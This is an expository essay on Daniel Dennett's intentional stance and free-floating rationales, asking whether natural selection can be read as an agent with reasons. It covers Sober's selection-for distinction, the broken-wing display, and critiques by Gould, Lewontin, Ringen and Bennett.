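# Dennett's "Mother Nature" and free-floating rationales: whether natural selection can be read as an agent with reasons

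## Three ways of predicting a system, and what natural selection does

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more or less common in a population because the organisms that carry them leave more or fewer offspring than others. It has no mind or plan, but biologists often write as if it did, saying that selection "sees" one trait and "ignores" another. Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), an American philosopher who worked mostly on the mind, thought this habit was sound. He used the old nickname Mother Nature for natural selection and treated it as if it were an agent, because he thought this reveals patterns that support prediction. He also held that living designs have free-floating rationales, which are reasons why a design is good that help explain why it exists, even though nobody ever had them in mind. Critics reply that all the facts can be stated without an agent,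 or that talk of an agent misleads biologists, or that it suits organisms but not the process that shaped them. Much of the argument goes back to a theory of prediction that Dennett first explained using the example of a chess computer.

### One chess computer, three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how someone playing against the computer might work out its next move.

One way to predict a chess computer's move is to record the physical state of every component, apply the laws of nature, and calculate what the machine will print. Dennett calls this the physical stance. It requires no knowledge of chess and no assumptions about what the machine is for or how well anyone built it, and in principle it always works. In practice there are too many variables to calculate, so people take the physical stance toward a computer mainly when something has gone wrong in an obvious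 way, such as when it has no power or there is water in it.

Someone with a copy of the program can follow its instructions by hand and work out the machine's move without knowing what the machine is made of. This is the design stance, which assumes that the system works as designed. The predictor can divide the design coarsely, into modules that propose and test strategies, or as finely as transistors and switches. People take the same stance toward a typewriter when they expect its bell to ring near the margin, and toward a shrub when they expect pruning to thicken it. The prediction fails when a part fails, which the predictor can't foresee from the program.

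Someone playing chess against a computer usually has neither the circuit readings nor the program, so they predict its reply by looking for its best move. If a pawn attacks the computer's queen, the player expects the computer to move the queen or make some stronger reply, because a rational opponent who wanted to win and could see the board would do so. In taking this intentional stance, the player credits the machine with information and goals, treats these as its beliefs and desires, and works out what it would be reasonable for the machine to do. By 1971 the best programs were already too complicated for their own designers to follow step by step, and Dennett observes that this kind of prediction worked when no other was manageable.

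The intentional stance assumes that the design is good as well as intact. A program that looks only four moves ahead will fall into a trap that is sprung on the fifth. An opponent who expected sound play will be surprised, but anyone who had read the code would have predicted the mistake. If a chip then overheats, predictions based on the code will be wrong too, and only physics will help. The intentional stance may also fail because the predictor doesn't know what information the machine has, because the position has no single best move, or because the machine is the better player.

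Dennett sets aside the question of whether a computer really believes anything. He defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The calculation is the same if they speak of stored information and goal specifications instead. The choice of stance is practical, so one person can take the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance when improving it and the physical stance when repairing it, without contradiction.

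### Economy, success and real patterns

We can choose which stance to take toward a system, but on one reading of Dennett, a system deserves the intentional stance only to the degree that the stance predicts it well and with much less effort than the alternatives. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, gives the example of an oxygen atom that is "eager" to complete its electron shell and therefore grabs two hydrogen atoms. This description gives a correct prediction, but it is unnecessary, because chemistry gives the same prediction with about as much effort, and someone who never spoke of eagerness would miss nothing.

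In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anyone ever finds that description, so an observer can miss a real pattern. His example is a picture of 900 dots, black or white, that form five black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one per dot. If only nine dots are out of place, the sender can instead give the rule for the bars and the addresses of the nine exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out one dot among 900, so the exceptions take 90 bits. As the noise increases, the list of exceptions grows until the rule saves nothing.

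Dennett extends the idea to agents with the Game of Life, a grid devised by the mathematician John Conway in which every cell is either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on comes on or stays on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. These rules are the grid's entire physics. An observer soon notices larger patterns, such as gliders, five-cell shapes that move diagonally across the grid, and "eaters", which destroy a glider in four ticks. Predicting in terms of gliders and eaters is much faster than updating every cell, but slightly risky, because stray debris can wreck either. In principle, one could build a universal computer out of such parts, on the order of ten trillion cells in size, and have it play chess. Dennett points out that someone who knew this could predict the grid's future by working out White's best move, instead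 of computing trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone else could know all the physical facts of this simple world and still overlook the chess player in it.

The more accurate stances require much more calculation. Where predictions conflict, those from the physical stance override those from the design stance, which in turn override those from the intentional stance. In a chess position, the intentional stance can usually rule out only about nine in ten of the legal moves. Dennett imagines two gamblers betting on the next dot in a noisy series, one using a crude rule that makes many errors and the other an elaborate rule that makes few. Both get rich, and he sees no reason to call only one of their patterns real. Astrology fails this test of profitable betting, since people have made money from its patterns only by selling them.

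Two people might interpret the same woman's beliefs differently, disagree about which of her actions were in character and which were noise, and still predict her behavior equally well over the years. Dennett accepts the awkward consequence that no deeper fact need settle who is right. This is tolerable as a claim about an acquaintance's motives, but less clearly so as a claim about the reason a wing has its shape.

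### How a variant spreads

The intentional stance depends on good design, but nobody designed animals. Dennett addresses this difficulty by imagining a distant planet full of unfamiliar moving things. If natural selection has been at work there, he argues, the creatures will respond to common events in ways that tend to keep their kind going, so a visitor can work out what they need, ascribe the matching beliefs and desires, and predict what they will do. He describes the assumption of optimal design as "grounded in faith in natural selection", so how reasonable it is depends on what selection does.

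The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, which Godfrey-Smith's chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes and then qualifies. The members of a population vary, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Suppose a wood holds 1,000 moths, 100 dark and 900 pale. Birds find the pale ones more easily, so a dark moth leaves three offspring on average and a pale one leaves two. If, for simplicity, the moths breed without sex, pass on their colour exactly, and die after breeding, the next generation has 300 dark moths and 1,800 pale ones. The dark share has risen from 10% to 14.3%.

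In general, if *p* is the share of the dark type and *W*<sub>D</sub> and *W*<sub>P</sub> are the average numbers of offspring of dark and pale moths, the new share is

*p′* = *pW*<sub>D</sub> / (*pW*<sub>D</sub> + (1 − *p*)*W*<sub>P</sub>).

Feeding each result back into the rule gives the following.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark moths (%) | 10.0 | 14.3 | 20.0 | 27.3 | 36.0 | 45.8 | 55.9 |

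No moth changed colour, and neither the moths nor anything else aimed at a darker population. With an advantage of 1% instead of 50%, the rise from a tenth to a half follows the same pattern but takes about 220 generations. Real populations are more complicated. Godfrey-Smith describes a case where tall individuals have slightly more offspring than short ones, but those offspring are slightly shorter than their parents. The two tendencies can cancel, so the population doesn't change even though all of Lewontin's conditions hold. Accidents also alter the shares, which biologists call drift.

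By Dennett's own standard, the rule above describes a real pattern, because it replaces an immense physical history of birds, bark and wings with one line of arithmetic. The rule contains no agent. Anyone who wants to add one therefore has to improve on this sort of arithmetic, and not only on the full physical detail, either by showing something the arithmetic leaves out or by reaching the same results with less work.

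Natural selection can make a complex trait such as an eye more likely by making its precursors more common, as Godfrey-Smith explains. Suppose that a certain genetic background is one mutation short of producing a working eye. That mutation is much more likely to occur if ten million animals carry the background than if only ten do. The precursors spread only because of what they did for their bearers at the time, not because they could later lead to an eye.

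### Fitness, adaptation and function

Biologists use the word *fitness* in two main ways. Realized fitness is the number of offspring an organism actually has. The other sense is a propensity to leave offspring, usually measured as an expected number, so an organism with an even chance of leaving ten offspring or none has a fitness of five, however many it actually leaves. Godfrey-Smith thinks a biologist could manage with realized fitness alone, since all parties agree about the underlying sequence of causes. The propensity sense is the one that invites comparison with a rational chooser, who also weighs outcomes by their probabilities.

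An adaptation is a trait that became or stayed common because it had some effect that helped its bearers survive and reproduce. That effect is the trait's function, so this definition depends on the trait's history. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but they are widespread because of the pumping. Von Bülow argues that the design stance should use a looser notion, in which ascribing a function to a thing means assuming that its features suit a certain effect and one another, and that it produces or once produced that effect. An archaeologist who finds a hammer head can infer the shape of the missing handle, and a palaeontologist similarly draws conclusions about a whole animal from one bone. On this view, neither inference requires a designer. Von Bülow is not sure that Dennett would agree.

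Suppose dark wings also warm up faster in the sun. If the warmth doesn't affect how many offspring a moth leaves, it is a by-product, even if the moth finds it pleasant. Separating the effect that mattered for reproduction from the by-products requires one more distinction.

### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the difference between "selection of" and "selection for" in 1984 with a child's toy. Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, describes the toy as a stack of platforms with holes that get narrower further down. Balls of several sizes start at the top, somebody shakes the toy, and only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, reach the bottom. So there has been selection of green balls, but selection for smallness. A small red ball would also have fallen through, and a large green ball would have stuck.

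In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) says there is selection *for* a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection *of* a trait when the organisms that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, whatever the cause.

There can be selection for a trait without selection of the type that has it. Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, revives another of Sober's examples, a population in which one type resists predators better, the other resists disease better, and the advantages are exactly equal. There is selection for both kinds of resistance, but no selection of either type, because neither spreads. Anyone who looked only at the unchanging totals would conclude that no selection was occurring.

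The sieve is a flawed picture of evolution because a sieve only removes things. The pale moths in the wood doubled in number in one generation, even though their share fell. Luque makes the same point with ten healthy birds on an island rich in food. One pair can metabolize food twice as fast as the others and so has more time to breed. Every bird leaves offspring and no variant disappears, but the fast metabolism still spreads. The distinction between *of* and *for* still holds, because it concerns which property causes the outcome, and removal is only one way a property can make a difference.

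### Organisms, selection and reasons

A moth dives when a bat approaches. An observer may predict the dive by supposing that the moth has detected the bat and wants to get away. Dennett similarly expects a mouse to avoid the hole where a cat is waiting and go to the one with cheese. The question of whether organisms are agents, or at least worth treating as agents, is about cases like these. In each, an individual acts within seconds, and what it does depends on what it can perceive.

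Whether natural selection is an agent is a separate question. The prediction is then about how a population changes over generations, and the supposed agent has no body or senses. The word *selection* suggests a chooser, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* recounts that Darwin compared nature with breeders who choose which of their animals will reproduce. Von Bülow takes the intentional stance toward animals but rejects it for the process that produced them. Philosophers of biology use the phrase *agential thinking* both for describing evolved things as agents that pursue goals by strategies and for describing evolution itself that way, which makes it easy to slide from one to the other.

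Dark wings hide a moth from birds, which is why dark moths became common in the wood. No moth needs to have known this. Is concealment a reason for the design, or only a cause of its spread? One could say that the reason is real but nobody had it, that Mother Nature had it, or that "reason" is a loose word for a fact about causes. Dennett's case for reasons without a reasoner has to be judged separately from whether the moth is an agent, since its colour would hide it even if it were as inert as a hammer.

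## Dennett's case that designs have reasons nobody had

When a predator comes near the nest, a parent bird of many ground-nesting species moves away as if it had a broken wing, and the predator goes after the parent instead of the chicks. Dennett (1983) used this display to introduce free-floating rationales in *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology*, a paper mainly about how scientists should describe what animals do before anyone knows how their brains process information.

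A bird that was really trying to deceive would have to reason roughly like this: "My chicks are on the ground, and I can't protect them from a predator that finds them. This one will find them soon unless I distract it. It would like to eat me, but it will chase me only if it thinks it has a fair chance of catching me. It would think so if it had evidence that I couldn't fly. So I should pretend my wing is broken."

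To reason through these steps, the bird would need beliefs about what the predator wants, what it believes now, and how false evidence would change its mind. Dennett thinks it extremely unlikely that any bird can reason this way. He thinks the bird more likely sees a predator and feels a sudden urge to do its odd dance, without knowing why. The dance might even be a simple reflex.

If so, we have to stop crediting the bird with the reasoning, but Dennett thinks we still need that reasoning to explain the dance. The dance evolved because it fools predators. Countless things happened to these birds' ancestors, and to explain why a predator near the nest now sets off this particular dance, we have to cite the fact that the dance deceived. Dennett asks who did appreciate this rationale, and answers: "Who else but Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody."

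When an animal is too stupid to have thought of the rationale for its behaviour, Dennett keeps the rationale only if the clever-looking behaviour is no coincidence. He then attributes it to "the evolving genotype" instead of the individual. Suppose frightened birds had always dropped a wing, and this sometimes misled a fox but never affected which birds raised more young. There would then be no rationale to attribute to the genotype, because there would have been no selection *for* misleading foxes.

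Nobody is tempted to credit a moth with the rationale for the eye spots on its wings, but that rationale still supports a prediction. Dennett doesn't expect to find eye spots where bats but no birds prey on moths, because a visual trick wouldn't work on a predator that can barely see. He suggests that people overlook such predictions because they are so obvious.

The name "free-floating rationale" has put off even readers who like the idea. Dennett (1995) admits in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* that it caused "terror or nausea" in some of them. Benzon (2015), in *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales*, accepts nearly everything in the story of the bird but thinks the term turns an observer's idea into a thing. On his view, a bird doesn't have to know that it is deceiving anyone, just as a rock doesn't have to know that it is hard. He thinks the rationale is a concept in our minds that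 matches a pattern in the world, made up of the parent, the chicks and the predator.

Dennett had already answered this sort of worry in a 2014 essay, *The Evolution of Reasons*, which Benzon quotes. Dennett argues that reasons existed before anyone could state them, just as asteroids had centres of gravity before any physicist thought of the idea. The comparison helps because a centre of gravity isn't an extra part of the asteroid. But the distribution of mass fixes where the centre of gravity is, so for the comparison to hold, a population's history would have to fix its rationales in a similar way. This is easy to accept for the broken-wing dance, since it is hard to think what else it could be good for. Other cases are less clear, and Dennett himself denies that a deeper fact always settles what a feature is for.

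### The argument of 1990

If nobody had the reason for a design, it isn't obvious why anyone should speak of Mother Nature at all. Dennett's fullest argument for doing so, in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990), runs roughly as follows.

1. People interpret texts, artifacts, other people and organisms in the same way and by the same standards.
2. In each case, they have to begin by assuming that the thing is well made for some purpose, or that the person has a good reason.
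3. Natural selection "recognizes" the reason why a design is good, in the sense that replication rewards the design.
4. Anyone who says that eyes are for seeing already relies on selection to discriminate in this way.
5. Biologists could avoid such language, but they would miss a pattern that permits prediction and supports counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in other circumstances.
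6. So biologists who want to know what a feature is for should take the intentional stance toward natural selection itself.

Dennett defends the idea of a single activity with examples. In 1900, divers found a complicated set of bronze gears in an ancient shipwreck off the Greek island of Antikythera. Historians wondered whether it was a clock or the machinery of a moving statue. They could not ask its maker, but they concluded that it was a planetarium because it would have been a good one. The periods of its wheels would have made it an accurate model of the planets' motions as the Greeks understood them.

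The same reasoning can count against a proposal. The French architectural historian Viollet-le-Duc thought that a medieval device called a cerce held up the stones of a cathedral vault during building. A later historian, John Fitchen, pointed out that the cerce would have been too weak when extended and would have left irregularities that the vaults don't have. Fitchen concluded that it was only an adjustable template.

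Even when we can ask people what they meant, the answer may not help. Dennett was once umpiring a baseball game when he jerked up his thumb, the signal for "out", while shouting "safe". He couldn't say which he had meant. He decided in favour of the shout because he was better at speaking than at signalling, and he observes that anyone else could have made the same judgment.

Organisms have no designer we could ask about their features, so Dennett proposes to consult Mother Nature by asking what a feature would be good for. We can assume the bronze gears were well designed because whoever built them presumably wanted them to work. For a bird, or for the creatures on Dennett's distant planet, that assumption has to rest on natural selection.

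Dennett's biological example is a bird that lays four eggs. An adaptationist starts by supposing that four is better for this bird than two, three, five or six, and asks what would make that true. Perhaps the parents can't feed five chicks. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chick's chance of surviving is 70% in a brood of three, 60% in a brood of four and 44% in a brood of five. Broods of three, four and five would then average 2.1, 2.4 and 2.2 survivors, so four is best.

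A biologist can measure these chances. If five eggs turn out to produce more survivors than four, the adaptationist looks for something the calculation left out rather than concluding that the bird is badly designed. A fifth chick might exhaust a parent that could otherwise breed again the next year. Dennett assumes optimal design because it gives the biologist a place to start, not because he believes everything in nature is for the best. He accepts that bad traits can become established and that the way embryos develop limits what selection can do.

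On Dennett's account, selection can "recognize" a good design without intelligence, because a design that turns up by accident spreads if it works. The failures die out, so we see only the successes, which makes the process look cleverer than it is.

Some biologists would prefer to give up all talk of purpose. Dennett agrees with them that there is "no stable intermediate position". A biologist who says that an eagle's wings are for flying has accepted that there was selection for flying, and not merely that flying birds survived. Dennett thinks that if selection could not discriminate in this way, there would be no basis for saying what any organ is for.

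It is fair to demand this of anyone who speaks of functions, but they can accept it without accepting Mother Nature. The child's toy that Sober described selects for smallness, but nobody thinks the toy recognizes that a ball is small. A biologist can likewise say that there was selection for flying without crediting selection with recognizing anything. To persuade that biologist, Dennett needs his claim about the missing pattern.

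He grants that we could describe every process of selection without intentional language, but the description would be cumbersome, with little generality and too much detail. A complete record of births and deaths among the ancestors of our ground-nesting bird would include every predator that followed a limping parent. But we couldn't learn from it whether the dance would have spread if the predators had ignored adult birds and hunted only for eggs. Someone who knows what the dance is for can see at once that it wouldn't have.

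The blog post *Nature's Mind* (2005) gives the similar example of ants that carry their dead out of the nest. This keeps the nest clean, but the ants are only reacting to oleic acid and have no concept of death or hygiene. The blogger is fairly confident that if corpses had given off some other chemical, ants would have evolved to react to that one. A reader replied that the ants would more likely have used a different strategy. So if we know the purpose, we may be able to infer that ants would have got rid of their dead somehow, but much less about how.

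### Engineers who hide their work

If a reason can exist without anyone having it, we should be able to discover it without knowing whether anyone had it. Dennett tests this by imagining a world in which engineers have been altering living things for ages. They have a purpose in mind for each change and hide the evidence of their work. He asks whether biologists in that world could tell which organisms the engineers had altered.

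The biologists might be lucky and find a signature left by the engineers. A Houston company, NovaGene, wrote a version of its name into the unused DNA of its products, using the letters that stand for amino acids. But engineers who wanted to stay hidden wouldn't do that. The biologists might also look for a design that selection could reach only by passing through worse ones, since selection doesn't favor a harmful change because it will be useful later. Even then, they would have to rule out a single lucky leap that skipped the worse designs.

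Dennett also imagines sending Martian biologists a laying hen, a Pekingese dog, a barn swallow and a cheetah, and asking which ones breeders had shaped. The hen neglects her eggs and the Pekingese could hardly survive in the wild, so the Martians might get those right. But the swallow likes to nest in buildings, so they might mistake it for a pet. The cheetah looks wild, but breeders have encouraged many of the same features in greyhounds. All the biologists Dennett asked agreed that artificial selection leaves no reliable marks.

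Dennett doesn't think this helps creationists. He considers secret engineers a fantasy with no evidence behind it, and if they did exist, natural selection could explain where they came from. He concludes that we can confirm why a design is good without finding out whether anyone ever thought of the reason. For example, the cheetah's long legs are for running whether or not anyone had that purpose in mind.

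The thought experiment is good support for the claim that there are reasons nobody had. It is weaker support for the idea that selection resembles an agent, because two very different processes can produce the same thing. The engineers would have known what they wanted before they began, and Dennett says in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* that selection never does. An engineer can take an existing machine and bend one of its parts, but selection can only keep one variant and discard another. Engineers also try to foresee side effects and keep the parts of a machine separate, while selection produces vast numbers of flawed designs and occasionally preserves a side effect that happens to be useful. This is one reason so many parts of living things do several jobs at once.

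Selection therefore has reasons only in retrospect. DNA has two strands, and enzymes can repair a copying error in one by using the other as a template. This made longer genomes possible, which allowed more complicated organisms to evolve. Dennett points out that Mother Nature had no plan to produce such organisms. Error repair became a reason for having two strands only when the organisms that depended on it did well, which he calls "retroactive endorsement". On this account, selection can't have a reason for a project that fails, although a human designer can.

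### Stories that come too easily

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked adaptationism in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. Dr Pangloss is the foolish philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who argues that every disaster is for the best. Gould and Lewontin complained that adaptationists can always make up a story about what a feature is for, and make up another when that one fails.

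One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was the shape of the Inuit face. Anthropologists explained it in 1950 as an adaptation to cold, and another researcher explained it in 1977 as an adaptation to heavy chewing. Gould and Lewontin allowed that the newer explanation might be right. But they wondered whether biologists should always look for another purpose when one explanation fails, or should sometimes consider that the feature might have no particular purpose. If an ingenious person can find a reason for any feature, free-floating rationales may be better evidence about the people who propose them than about the organism.

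Dennett first heard of the paper from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who told him it had shown adaptationism to be "completely bankrupt". He read it and disagreed. In 1983 he held that Gould and Lewontin had found mistakes that careless adaptationists make, but no fundamental objection to the method. By 1990 he was stressing that a plausible story is not proof, and that each story has consequences elsewhere that biologists can check.

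Some stories do turn out to be wrong. Certain sea turtles cross the Atlantic between their feeding and breeding grounds. One explanation was that the habit began when Africa and South America had only just started to separate, and that the turtles kept crossing as the gap slowly widened. Dennett was fond of this story, but the dates turned out not to match.

Dennett agrees that adaptationists have been lazy about testing, and he recommends some rules of thumb from the evolutionary biologist George Williams. Under these rules, biologists shouldn't explain something as an adaptation if physics already explains it, if it follows from the general way bodies develop, or if it is a by-product of another adaptation. Maple leaves, for example, fall because of gravity, so we don't need to ask how the trees benefit from that.

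Yet Dennett thinks further inquiry can overturn any of these rules. The bright colour of autumn leaves used to be a by-product of losing chlorophyll. Now tourists pay to see it, so people in New England protect the brightest trees, and the colour has begun to help the trees that have it. He doesn't believe anyone will find a strict test for when to stop looking for a purpose, and he expects better explanations to replace worse ones in the ordinary way.

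Dennett also argues that the critics rely on the method themselves. The palaeontologist Niles Eldredge praised a study by Dan Fisher, who had worked out that Jurassic horseshoe crabs swam on their backs at 15 to 20 centimetres per second. Eldredge thought the idea of adaptation added nothing to this work. Dennett replies that the bodies alone don't even prove that the crabs swam, and that Fisher could infer a speed only by assuming that they swam at the best speed for their build.

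Gould, too, had accepted an adaptive explanation of why some cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years, but never every 15 or 16. A predator that appears every two, four or eight years would regularly coincide with a 16-year cicada, but only rarely with one whose cycle is a prime number of years. Dennett didn't know whether anyone had properly confirmed this explanation, but he thought Gould was right to accept it in the meantime.

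These replies deal well with the charge that adaptationist stories are untestable, since a biologist can test and reject any one of them. They are less successful against the complaint that if every failure leads to a new search for a purpose, no result will ever count as showing that there wasn't one.

Dennett defends Richard Dawkins's explanation of why flounders lie on their sides, with one eye moved across the skull, rather than on their bellies as skates do. Dawkins suggested that the first fish to try lying on their bellies did worse in the short term than those that lay on their sides. Dawkins had no fossils to show this and was arguing from the theory of selection. Dennett compares him to a meteorologist who assumes that hurricanes have physical causes. But the meteorologist rules out only supernatural causes, while an adaptationist who always assumes a purpose also rules out accidents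 and by-products, which are natural.

### What the assumption has predicted

The better answer to Gould and Lewontin is that looking for reasons has led biologists to things they didn't know were there. Dennett puts this as a challenge to explain why the intentional stance works if there is no design in the living world.

One of his examples is the discovery of endorphins. Scientists found receptors in the brain that fit morphine precisely. Selection can't have produced them in anticipation of a drug, so the scientists reasoned that the body must make its own substance that fits them, probably when a painkiller would help. They looked for one and found it.

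A more elaborate case is genomic imprinting, in which some genes work differently depending on which parent they came from. The biologists David Haig and Mark Westoby tried to explain it in 1989. Suppose a female has young by several males, and the young feed from her body while they develop. In each offspring, a gene from the father gains if that offspring takes as much as it can, while a gene from the mother does better if she keeps something back for her other young, who may carry it too. Haig and Westoby predicted that imprinting would occur where there is such a conflict.

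Mouse embryos fit the prediction. They produce a growth-promoting protein called IGF-II and receptors that bind the surplus and destroy it. The embryo makes these receptors mainly from the mother's copy of the gene. Chickens should have no such contest, because a chick can't influence how much yolk its egg receives, and the corresponding receptors in chickens don't bind to IGF-II at all. Dennett compares Haig to someone who tells a hardworking molecular biologist which rock to look under and what the treasure will look like.

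A method that only produced stories to fit known facts wouldn't have led to these impressive results, but it is less clear that they depend on treating selection as an agent. The search for endorphins needed only the assumption that the body makes a molecule to fit its opiate receptors, which belongs to the design stance. In the case of imprinting, the parties with something like interests are the mother's genes and the father's genes, and those interests conflict. Dennett describes Haig as having predicted Mother Nature's next move, but Haig and Westoby's argument relies on that conflict and doesn't need selection as a third party.

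### Reasons before reasoners

In later work Dennett says more plainly that selection has no reasons of its own. *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (Dennett, 2009) compares a lobster trap with the sieve that a caddis fly larva uses to collect food from water. The two have similar features for similar reasons. People have understood and discussed most of the reasons for the trap, and some are set out in a patent application. Dennett says the reasons for the sieve aren't represented anywhere, either in the larva's brain or in the process of selection that produced it.

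The title comes from MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin, who complained in 1868 that on Darwin's theory one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks Darwin showed just this, and that Alan Turing later showed something similar about computing. Before Turing, "computers" were people, many with degrees in mathematics, who did calculations for scientists and engineers. Turing realised that a machine could do the same work without knowing what arithmetic is. Similarly, a cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, and it doesn't need to know why this is a good idea.

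Dennett calls this competence without comprehension, a main theme of his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*. A 2017 New Statesman review mentions his example of termites, which build elaborate mounds without blueprints. One mound looks remarkably like Gaudí's Sagrada Família church in Barcelona. Dennett asks how a process that understands nothing could eventually produce designers like Gaudí, who understand what they are building.

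Dennett's case depends on two meanings of "why", which he calls "how come" and "what for". To explain how come a bird drags its wing, a biologist can describe how birds that did so lost fewer chicks, and how the habit spread, without saying that it is for anything. If asked what it is for, the biologist will say that it lures predators away. Dennett holds that the early world had causes but no purposes, and that selection gradually made "what for" questions answerable. He thinks there was no first moment when this happened, just as there was no sharp line between nonliving and living things.

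Dennett's wording varies on who, if anyone, has the reason. In 1983 he attributed it to the genotype, and in 1990 he credited selection with an "emergent appreciation" of it. By 2014 he was calling selection an "automatic reason finder" with no mind or reasons of its own. Rouse, in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, summarises that last account as saying that organisms have the reasons but can't represent them. The simplest way to reconcile these statements is to treat the reason as a fact about the design, namely what it is good for and why it is there. "Mother Nature" is then a way of speaking about that fact and doesn't name anyone who has the reason.

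### Three claims of different strength

Dennett's texts support at least three claims, and he doesn't always distinguish them. The weak claim is that living designs have reasons that nobody represented. The middle claim is that it is useful to speak of these reasons as an agent's. The strong claim is that we need to speak this way to see the pattern at all.

Dennett makes the weak claim throughout his work on the subject, from the broken-wing display to the caddis fly, and the example of the hidden engineers supports it well. A biologist who dislikes the word "reason" could accept most of it as a claim about what was selected for. Dennett wants to say a little more, because saying what something is for also means saying that it is good at something, but the weak claim doesn't require an agent.

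*Darwin's Dangerous Idea* is the best text for the middle claim. In it, Dennett suggests that we might treat a species as an agent, jokingly personify selection as Mother Nature, or avoid such vivid language altogether. He adds that "the analyses we do will have the same logic in any case". One would defend a helpful shorthand this way, and the predictions about eye spots and imprinting are the sort of evidence such a defense needs.

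The same book also supports the strong claim, since Dennett later calls talk of Mother Nature's reasons "unavoidable". In 1990 he had said that without such talk we would miss a real pattern. Von Bülow attributes the strong claim to Dennett and argues against it. But Dennett also granted in 1990 that we could describe selection without such language, and the drawback he mentioned was that the description would be a long and detailed history. The rule for the spread of dark moths avoids that drawback without bringing in an agent.

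The practice Dennett finds unavoidable may be asking what a feature is good for. The horseshoe crabs are strong evidence that it is unavoidable, because it is hard to see how Fisher could have estimated their speed otherwise. But we can ask what speed suits a body of a certain shape without supposing that anyone preferred it. Dennett doesn't separate the two, because he thinks people who ask such questions are already taking the intentional stance. He says that when engineers take apart a rival company's machine, they are trying to work out what its designers had in mind. That is true because the machine had designers, but the design stance might be enough for the crab.

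## The case that selection explains design without a selecting mind

Some philosophers think biologists can do without Mother Nature. They hold that any true statement about her can be replaced by a true statement about causes that leaves out only the agent. Elliott Sober provided the means to do this in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*.

### From choices to causes

The translations rest on Sober's causal notion of selection *for* a trait. In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, Sober (2010) repeats the book's claim that a trait is an adaptation for doing something if it evolved because it was selected for, and it was selected for because it did that thing.

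Take the statement that Mother Nature chose the broken-wing dance because it deceives predators. On Sober's definitions, it comes to three claims:

1. Some ancestors of these birds danced when a predator came near, and others didn't.
2. Dancing caused the birds that did it to raise more young, and it had this effect by deceiving predators.
3. The dance became common because of this.

"Chose" now refers to a difference in the number of young, and "because it deceives" refers to how that difference came about. Any of the three claims could be false. For example, if the dance had helped only by warning the bird's mate, the second claim would be false even though the dance had spread.

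Biologists can often test such claims by experiment. For hearts, Sober suggests asking how well animals would do if their hearts thumped without pumping, or pumped in silence. Where two genes always occur together, biologists can disable one, then the other, then both, and compare the results. Although the experimenters have minds, the process they are studying doesn't need one. Their results bear directly only on animals alive now, so a biologist who wants to know why hearts first spread also has to assume that pumping helped early animals in much the same way.

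Selection resembles thought in one way. A woman may want to meet the mayor without wanting to meet the worst driver in town, even if they are the same person. Similarly, there can be selection for dark wings but not for warming up quickly, even if exactly the same moths do both. Sober points out that ordinary statements about causes also work this way, so the resemblance is no evidence of a mind. A moth's darkness causes birds to miss it, but its quick warming doesn't, even though the same moth has both traits.

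"Chose" suggests that Mother Nature looked over every possible design, while Sober's translation compares a trait only with the alternatives present in the population. This is an improvement, since a bird can do well by dancing badly if its rivals don't dance at all. But the translation loses the sense in which a reason counts in favour of something, rather than merely causing it. It keeps reproduction as a standard of success without implying that reproduction is good or that anything aims at it. It also doesn't help a biologist think of deception as an explanation for the dance, although it specifies what would make that explanation true.

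Dennett complained in 1990 that descriptions of selection without an agent lack generality and contain too much detail. Sober's best counterexample is the geneticist R. A. Fisher's 1930 model of the sex ratio. Suppose a population has 60 males and 40 females, which mate at random and produce 120 young. Every young animal has one father and one mother, so the males average two offspring each and the females three. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, a parent that produces only daughters will have 50% more grandchildren than one that produces only sons. There is then selection for producing daughters until males no longer outnumber females.

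This reasoning applies to any species that meets the conditions, whatever its members look like and however they live. It also supports claims about what would have happened if females had been in excess. Dennett thought we would lose both this generality and these counterfactual claims. Sober has similar models in mind for foraging and cooperation, but agrees that there is little to say about what all cases of selection have in common. Nobody has a comparable equation for broken-wing dances. We understand that case because we know what deception is and know enough about foxes to see why one would fall for it.

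### Ringen, Bennett and the dull engineer

Dennett thought that explaining an action by someone's beliefs and explaining a wing by its rationale were the same kind of explanation. In 1993 the philosophers Jon Ringen and Jonathan Bennett criticized this view from opposite directions.

Ringen argued that biologists can establish selection for a trait without appealing to what Mother Nature "had in mind". As Dennett (1993) reports in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Ringen thought that if a system really has purposes, we can predict how it will respond to new circumstances by asking what response would be appropriate. Selection falls short of this because it can only filter. A suitable variant will spread if it turns up, but the need for it does nothing to produce it. Ringen therefore gave Dennett the choice of accepting that the purposes we see in evolution reduce to a mechanism or following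 Aristotle and saying that nature contains real, irreducible purposes.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) objects to the separate claim that we can't say what an animal believes without assumptions about Mother Nature's intentions. People attributed thoughts and wants to one another for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution. Bennett thinks they relied on how a creature behaves, or would behave, in various surroundings.

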